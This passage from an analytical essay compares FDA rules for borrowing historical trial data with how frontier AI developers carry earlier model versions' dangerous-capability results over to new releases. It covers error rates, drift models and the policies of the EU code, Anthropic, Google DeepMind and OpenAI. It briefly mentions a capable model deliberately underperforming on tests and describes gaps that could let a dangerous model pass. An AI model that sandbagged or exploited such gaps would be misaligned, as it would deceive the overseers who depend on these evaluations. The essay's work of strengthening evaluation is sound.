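False reassurances also accumulate when evaluations don't use earlier versions' results. If ten versions in a row are at the threshold, and each faces an independent test with a 5% rate of false reassurance, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If the rate is allowed to reach 10%, that chance can reach 65%. These are worst cases, since a harmless version cannot cause a false reassurance. But the same arithmetic applies when a developer adjusts a model after each failure and retests it until it passes.

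*Online error control for platform trials* (Robertson, Wason and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in trials that test many treatments over several years. With 20 useless treatments, each tested at the 2.5% level, the chance of at least one false positive reached 40%.

Borrowing makes the tests less independent because they share the same old data. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) simulated studies that compare several groups with one control group. With enough drift, the chance of at least one false positive approached 100% when researchers pooled the old controls or used a prior without a robust component.

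The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the planned tests. Keeping the chance of false reassurance at 5% over ten releases means allowing 0.5% per test, which lengthens the shortest test from 29 failures in a row to 51. A harmless model with a 2% success rate then passes 36% of the time, down from 56%.

This requires a limit on the number of releases. For an endless series, the evaluator could spend half of the remaining budget each time: 2.5% on the first release, 1.25% on the second, and so on. The tenth release would then need to fail 95 attempts in a row, and a harmless model with a 2% success rate would pass only 15% of the time. Feng and colleagues discuss this problem under the name "alpha-death". They propose counting errors only within a window of recent decisions, so that each test's share of the budget becomes available again when the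 test leaves the window.

Other methods return some of the budget after every rejected null hypothesis and control the share of rejections that are wrong. Here, rejecting the null means passing a model, so each pass would make the next one easier. A developer could build up budget with trivial releases and use it to pass a risky one. Feng and colleagues foresaw a similar trick, in which a company alternates between two equivalent products to collect approvals. Their policy therefore returns budget only for updates shown to be better than the previous benchmark.

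Researchers disagree about whether to correct for multiple testing at all. Robertson and colleagues describe formal error control across distinct treatments as controversial, but potentially desirable when the treatments are related. Correction also makes real effects harder to detect. In STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial, three of seven treatments met the uncorrected 2.5% level, but only one met a Bonferroni limit planned for 20 treatments.

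There is a reasonable case for controlling error per release, since each release is a separate decision and a developer's other releases do not make a model more dangerous. A limit per series also gives developers a reason to make fewer, larger changes, which are harder to predict from earlier results. But if one false reassurance could lead to severe and irreversible harm, whether one ever occurs matters more to the public than the rate per test, so the limit should cover a series, or at least a stated window. Over ten releases, this raises the minimum number of attempts by 22 per version, which is practical unless each attempt is very expensive.

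*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) offers such a guarantee for AI systems that analyse experiments. Before deployment, each proposed version must have a low type I error rate on newly simulated data. The chance of ever deploying a version whose true error rate is above the limit stays below a preset level, however many updates follow. The method can keep testing because simulated data are easy to generate, which is not true of data from long agent runs or laboratory trials.

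### Models that expect drift

An evaluator who expects change between releases can include it in the statistical model. The best-known example comes from platform trials, in which several treatments share a control group and join or leave at different times. A treatment that joins late has few control patients from its own period, and earlier control patients may differ from them. *The Bayesian Time Machine* (Saville, Berry and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to use all the control patients. FDA's draft guidance mentions a Bayesian time adjustment of this kind in GBM AGILE, a platform trial for the brain cancer glioblastoma.

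The time machine divides the trial into periods and models each patient's log odds of responding as

baseline + effect of the treatment + effect of the period

The period effects α follow a smooth path:

α(t) ~ N(2α(t − 1) − α(t − 2), 1/τ)

Each effect should lie close to the line through the previous two. The parameter τ, estimated partly from the data, sets how close. Treatments that stay in the trial for several periods show how much of a change is due to time.

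Saville's team simulated ten periods with 100 patients each. In lecture slides with the same title as the paper, Saville (2023) reports an improvement of about 20% in power and in mean squared error over using only controls from the same period. According to the paper's abstract, the method carries a risk of small bias and slightly more type I errors. The gain can also disappear, as in PRINCIPLE, a COVID-19 trial where the drift was too uncertain for older controls to add anything to the estimate for the drug budesonide.

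The method assumes that time affects every treatment equally on the log-odds scale. Bofill Roig, König and colleagues (2022) warn in *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls* that unequal effects may bias estimates and make type I errors much more frequent. Trials are usually too small to detect whether the effects differ.

The time machine would not borrow an earlier model version's success rate, because a new version corresponds to a new treatment, and the method gives every treatment its own effect with a non-informative prior. It could correct for changes in the test if evaluators reran some older models with the new tools, or it could combine internet-only control groups from several human trials. Replacing time periods with model versions would keep the smoothing but lose the overlapping treatments that made the drift measurable.

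*Optimizing a Bayesian hierarchical adaptive platform trial design for stroke patients* describes a simpler smoothing model that pulls the effects of adjacent periods towards each other. Chained borrowing implicitly makes a similar assumption, because a fixed discount treats rises and falls between releases as equally likely.

A bias parameter allows for a change in one direction. The evaluator writes

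θ_new = θ_old + δ, with δ ~ N(m, s²)

where θ is the log odds of success and m is the expected rise. FDA says such a parameter might be suitable when there is reliable evidence of the size of the bias. Suppose the earlier version succeeded on 2 of 100 tasks and s is 0.5. If m is zero, the new version has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous before any testing, and would pass untested. If the evaluator expects the odds to triple, as they might in six months at METR's pace, the chance is 25%. The new version then needs about 17 failures in a row to pass. That is fewer than 29, but a model at the threshold passes 17% of the time.

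Another approach estimates the rise by fitting a trend to past versions' results. *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* examines flexible curves and models that let the effect of time differ between treatments. For AI models, the main obstacle is a lack of data. Suppose three earlier versions each succeeded on about 2 of 100 tasks. Even if the log odds follow a straight line, the 95% range for the next version's odds runs from less than one-eighth of the central estimate to more than eight times it, so the forecast barely narrows the plausible success rates for the new version.

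A fitted trend also assumes that whatever produced past changes will keep working the same way. Pu, Gao and colleagues warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that when AI systems revise their improvement process, earlier verification results may no longer hold. A trend fitted before such a revision may no longer hold either.

All three models fail to predict a sudden jump. Smoothing predicts a change similar to the recent ones, a bias parameter predicts a rise of about the stated size, and a trend predicts that the line will continue. After a long run of releases without jumps, the estimated drift is small and the prior is at its narrowest. Only the new version's own successes can then correct the prediction, and a version at the threshold produces few successes in a short test.

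### Borrowing that can only raise concern

An evaluator can avoid this risk by letting earlier results count against a new version but never in its favour. The new version must pass the strict test on its own results, and again with the earlier results added at half weight. The next table applies this rule to the test with 61 attempts, which allows two successes without borrowing.

| Earlier version's successes in 100 | Successes allowed in 61 | Passes a model at 10% | Passes a model at 2% |
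|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 2 | 4.9% | 88% |
| 8 or 9 | 1 | 1.3% | 65% |
| 10 or 11 | 0 | 0.2% | 29% |
| 12 or more | never passes | 0% | 0% |

The rate of false reassurance never exceeds 4.9%, however large the drift, because every model that passes would also have passed without borrowing. The rule gives extra protection when the predecessor was close to the threshold, where a modest rise in capability matters most. It also helps when a capable model deliberately underperforms but its predecessor did not, because the older scores still count.

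Using a predecessor's results also causes more false alarms about versions that are safer than their predecessors. If a developer removes a dangerous capability and brings the rate down to 2%, a predecessor's score of 8 in 100 raises the false alarm rate from 12% to 35%. If the predecessor scored 12 in 100, the new version cannot pass, and the developer would need a longer test to show that the change had worked.

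A prior that looks pessimistic does not guarantee that borrowing is one-directional. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an assessor who is certain that new software is more reliable than the product it replaces. It shows that using the old product's reliability as the prior, which seems cautious, gives optimistic predictions once test results arrive.

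For example, suppose a model is equally likely to have a safe success rate of 2% or a dangerous one of 50%. After ten failures, the chance that it is dangerous is 0.1%. If the dangerous rate is 10% instead, the prior looks milder, but ten failures leave a 30% chance of danger. Ten failures almost rule out a rate of 50% but are much weaker evidence against 10%. Requiring the new version to pass without the earlier results removes this loophole.

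One-directional borrowing can save attempts only on versions that fail. A good earlier score has no effect, so passing still takes at least 29 attempts with no successes, or 61 with two. After an earlier score of 12 or more in 100, no result in 61 attempts would be good enough to pass, so the evaluator can skip the test and treat the new version as dangerous. After a score of 8 or 9, testing can stop at the second success instead of the third, which cuts the average test from 29 attempts to 20 for a model at the threshold.

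## What carries over from drug regulation to AI evaluation

A developer that wants an earlier version's good score to count in a new version's favour has to show that the score is still relevant. Drug companies must do the same when they borrow data from old trials, and their regulator has set out in detail what it expects. Rules for AI also allow earlier results to count, but through triggers and exemptions rather than discount factors or calculated error rates.

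### What FDA expects of a borrowed prior

In its draft guidance of January 2026, FDA first asks whether a company needs to borrow earlier data at all. It wants a strong justification that covers both how relevant the old data are and whether a trial without them is feasible. Companies have mostly proposed priors based on earlier data for trials in children and rare diseases, where patients are scarce. An AI developer could make a similar case for using earlier models' results in a laboratory trial with human participants, but hardly in a cheap cyber test.

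A drug company has to fix the prior and the rules for choosing sources before the trial starts. FDA adds that it can help to choose the borrowing method before seeing the results that the company will borrow. An AI developer could do this by publishing the discount for an earlier version's results before it has tested that version. It would also have to fix the tasks, the number of attempts, the threshold and the passing rule. Nothing technical prevents this, but according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in 2024 and now requires an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. Its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. When tests change that often, a prior built from one may also not fit the next.

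FDA also expects a search for all relevant evidence, including evidence that casts doubt on the drug, and a list of excluded sources with reasons. For a model, the search would cover every snapshot of the earlier versions, outside evaluators' results, abandoned tests and any alarming results users got after release. Selective reporting can make the earlier versions look much safer than they were. A model exactly at the 10% threshold has a 12% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row. If a developer tests five such snapshots and reports only the one that looks safest, there is a 48% chance that the borrowed record will show no successes. Developers hold most of this evidence about their own models and could list it today, though outsiders would struggle to check that the list was complete.

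To judge whether old trial data are relevant, FDA considers how recent they are and whether the old and new trials had similar patients, treatment conditions and outcome measures. It also considers how each trial dealt with complications such as patients stopping treatment. For an AI model, the corresponding questions are whether both versions attempted the same tasks with the same tools, token budget and safeguards, and how evaluators scored refusals, cheating and runs that hit the budget limit. Developers can answer these questions from their own records, but they can't yet say with much confidence how much the additional training has changed the dangerous capability, because measured changes between versions vary widely.

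Data on individual patients let a statistician check whether the old data are relevant and adjust for differences between the old and new groups. The equivalent for a model is a record of every attempt, with its task, settings, transcript and result. An analyst could then leave out tasks that have changed, or give more weight to those that resemble the new ones. Developers have these records for tests they ran themselves, but regulators may see only a few. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires developers to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office, the EU body that receives them, can ask for more.

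The company also has to simulate conflicts between the new data and the prior over a wide range of true effects, including no effect. An evaluator would hold the old score fixed and vary the new version's true success rate, including rates at and above the threshold. This takes minutes for a simple count of successes. FDA also wants complex designs compared with simpler ones. For many borrowing designs, that comparison would show no improvement in error rates, because a test with the same passing rule and no prior has exactly the same error rates.

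Last, the company reports how much the prior influences the result. The FDA suggests reporting the prior's average, its effective sample size over the plausible range of outcomes, and the ratio of that size to the new trial's. In the running example that ratio is about five to one, so readers would see that the prior outweighs the new data. The company then repeats the analysis with more and less borrowing. AI developers could report all of this now.

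FDA advises against measuring a prior's influence by the rise in the type I error rate, for two reasons. Borrowing already assumes that the old data are relevant, so judging it by what happens when there is no effect is inconsistent. Dynamic methods also borrow less when the new data conflict with the old. Both reasons are weak for a short capability test, because the test is meant to find out whether the old score still applies, and ten attempts are too few for dynamic methods to detect most conflicts. Evaluators should report the rate of false reassurance at the threshold anyway, as an error rate in its own right.

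### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU code

The voluntary EU code gives developers of the most advanced models one way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. It relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

A model can serve as the reference if it has been through the full risk assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report. A model that was on the market before the code was published does not have to meet these conditions. In both cases, the developer must know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The code assumes that developers know enough about their own models.

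The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the risk than with the reference model.
2. On light-weight, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk, all the new model's scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
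3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has materially risen.

For the second and third conditions, the developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluations for that risk before release. The developer also does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the report's six-monthly updates. The European Commission does not list the developer's own evaluations among these exemptions, so the developer still has to run them.

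This is a form of test-then-pool, with the benchmarks as the test of agreement. If the new model meets the conditions, the verdict on the reference model fully replaces the outside evaluation, which amounts to a discount factor of 1 for that part of the evidence. Otherwise, the factor is 0.

How often the rule goes wrong depends partly on the margin. If the new model is only as capable as the old one, it has about a 50% chance of scoring higher on a large benchmark. With four independent benchmarks and no margin, it would score no higher on all four only about 6% of the time. The rule therefore needs a margin, but the code doesn't specify one. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, where each model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the margin would have to be about 3.7 percentage points for an equally capable model to qualify 95% of the time.

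A large general improvement would exceed a margin of that size. Going from 2% to 10% on the dangerous tasks multiplies the odds of success by 5.4. If training had raised the odds equally on all tasks, the new model would score about 84% on the general benchmark instead of 50%. The rule is much weaker when training improves the dangerous skill and little else, because the general benchmark score then barely changes. The benchmarks specific to the risk should detect that improvement, but a light-weight one may have too few tasks. Suppose it had ten tasks like those in the running example and the reference model had failed them all. A new model at the 10% threshold would also fail all ten 35% of the time.

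The developer's own evaluations limit the harm if they are thorough. But the exemption removes the independent check exactly when the developer has concluded that nothing important has changed.

The provision may also allow capabilities to creep up. Minor increases do not count, and once a model qualifies as similarly safe, the code does not clearly prevent the developer from using it as the reference for the next model. Small increases could then add up to a large one, as in the "bio-creep" that Feng and colleagues studied. Comparing every new model with the last one that outsiders had fully evaluated would prevent this. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete whatever it skipped, and five or more new releases could appear in that time.

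### When developers test again

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the features that developers' policies share. Anthropic used to have a numerical rule, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. This meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, measured by automated tests in risky domains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the increase in training compute that would have produced it, so better algorithms count as well as larger training runs. A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the official in charge of the policy ordered an assessment, which they could do at any time.

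The company therefore relied fully on the old verdict until a new version reached the limit, then disregarded it. A version that became dangerous before reaching the limit would always pass unless someone at the company intervened. Safety depended on the earlier model being far enough below the threshold that no successor could cross it before the next full assessment.

METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months gives a rough idea of how far that is. The next table assumes that the odds of success grow at the same pace. The third column gives the highest true success rate the earlier version could have for later versions to stay below 10% until the next assessment. The fourth gives the shortest test that could show the earlier version's rate is lower than that, with at most a 5% chance of false reassurance.

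| Time until the next full assessment | Growth in odds | Highest safe starting rate | Failures in a row needed | Passes a model at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (every version tested) | none | 10% | 29 | 56% |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 5.9% | 50 | 36% |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 3.4% | 88 | 17% |

A developer with five releases in six months could run one test of 88 attempts instead of five tests of 29 attempts each, 145 in total. This would save 57 attempts, but the longer test raises many more false alarms, and it covers the later versions only if none of them improves faster than average.

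Anthropic has tried both parts of this approach. Its first policy called for full assessments every three months and a sixfold buffer below each threshold. In 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months because frequent evaluations were taking teams' time away from more comprehensive ones and from developing better methods. That change is defensible, since a careful test twice a year may catch more than a hurried one every quarter. The same year, it replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts, arguing that the science of evaluations was too immature to set a precise buffer size. This amounts to an admission that the company could not reliably bound drift.

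The July 2026 policy has no numerical trigger. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. If a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any analysed before, the analysis is due within 30 days. Similar models can share an analysis if Anthropic justifies grouping them.

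These rules apply more to published analysis than to testing, and Anthropic's system cards still report new tests for each release. The comparison with all previously analysed models has the advantage over the EU provision that a series of small, unanalysed improvements cannot raise the baseline. But "significantly" is so vague that nobody outside the company can work out what discount the rule implies or how often it would miss a dangerous model.

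Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and the company believes the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. To detect a gain, the company compares the later version with the last fully assessed checkpoint, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. It may also run short versions of its dangerous-capability tests.

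This is more permissive than ordinary test-then-pool, because a clear improvement does not by itself stop the borrowing. That makes sense if the last assessed version was far below the threshold. Google DeepMind tries to ensure this with "alert thresholds", which it sets to get a warning before a model can reach a dangerous level between assessments. They serve the same purpose as the 3.4% in the table. The company may change them or test more often if progress speeds up, which is sensible, but it has to notice the faster progress in time.

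OpenAI relies less on explicit comparisons between versions. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company evaluates covered models before deployment and compares the results with performance levels set beforehand. Evidence from other deployed models contributes to an overall judgement, so its weight is unknown. OpenAI treats one round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. An evaluator who took the same view of an earlier version's score would not centre a prior on it, because the true rate is probably higher. The company also reports treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which in effect makes "the model is dangerous" the null hypothesis.

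### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug company that wants to borrow data has to justify departing from an established default, the 2.5% limit on false positives. AI evaluation seems to have no equivalent. The European Commission lists adequate sample sizes and statistical power as examples of what makes an evaluation sound, but it sets no maximum error rate against which to check a borrowing rule. It does ask developers for a safety margin that accounts for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other things. A regulator could use that phrase to ask how often an earlier version's results had correctly predicted the next version's.

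The harms from the two errors also differ more than in most drug trials. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Suppose a false alarm costs a developer $10 million in delays. If every false reassurance led to a $1 billion loss, a false reassurance would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the developer should pass a model only if the probability of danger is below 1%. If one false reassurance in ten led to such a loss, the limit would be about 9%. Both loss rates are guesses, but the tenfold difference between them matters more than most choices of prior. False alarms can harm the public too, since stronger safeguards may obstruct legitimate biomedical research.

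Patients with a rare disease may suffer both when regulators approve a useless drug and when they reject a good one. This is part of the case for looser error limits in such trials. An AI developer gains when its model passes, but other people would bear most of the harm if a dangerous model passed.

A model's developer usually chooses the tasks, the threshold and any prior. Under the EU code, developers define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement and has limited external accountability.

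Control over the threshold is more valuable to a developer than control over the prior. Raising the threshold from 10% to 15% cuts the shortest test from 29 attempts to 19, and it requires no earlier results. Documenting the prior is therefore worth little unless someone independent also reviews the tasks and the threshold. Drug companies design their own trials too, but FDA asks to see the prior, the success criteria and the simulations early enough to comment before the trial begins.

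Drug regulators can also have a biological reason to expect similar effects in different groups of patients. Analysts of two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, borrowed adult data for supporting analyses of children's trials. FDA's reviewers accepted this because type 2 diabetes works in a similar way in children and adults, even though it progresses differently. AI developers change a model deliberately, usually to make it more capable, and there is no comparable theory of which kinds of training leave a dangerous capability unchanged.

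### Rerunning old models

AI evaluators can test the old model again, which gives them a large advantage over trial statisticians, who can't put an old trial's patients through a new one. When two trials differ in method, FDA suggests reanalysing the old data using the new trial's planned method. It warns that this may be impossible if the old trial did not collect the necessary data, and that it can introduce bias by fitting the analysis to lucky results. Rerunning a model avoids both problems because it produces fresh results under the new conditions.

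Rerunning the earlier version can change whether the new version passes. Suppose the earlier version succeeded on 2 of 100 tasks last year but succeeds on 6 of 100 when the evaluator gives it better tools. With the old score at half weight, there is a 97% probability, before the new version makes any attempts, that its success rate is below the 10% threshold. With the rerun score at half weight, the probability is 76%. Ten failures in a row by the new version raise it to only 87%, so ten attempts are no longer enough for it to pass.

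Such a rerun does not show how training has changed the new version. To study that, a developer could rerun a series of old models under identical conditions, apply its borrowing rule to each successive pair, and count how often the rule would have passed a version that full testing shows to be dangerous. This count would be the most direct evidence available on whether borrowing works, and drug developers have nothing quite like it. At the average cost of AISI's cyber runs, 100 attempts with each of ten versions would come to about $10,000.

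The record would still be short, because ten versions give only nine changes from one version to the next. Even if none of the nine was a dangerous jump, the chance of one at the next release could be as high as 28% at the usual 95% confidence level. Developers could combine their records, but only if their models change in similar ways. Outside evaluators could check the results only while they still had access to the old models.

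Cheap testing also weakens the argument for borrowing earlier results. An evaluator who can afford 100 more attempts with the old model can usually afford 100 with the new one, which bear directly on the decision. Rerunning the old model is worth the money when it is much cheaper to run than the new one, or when one set of results will inform many later releases. Neither is likely in trials with human participants, where most of the cost is for the people and the laboratory. A developer that can afford only one such trial should use it to test the new model.
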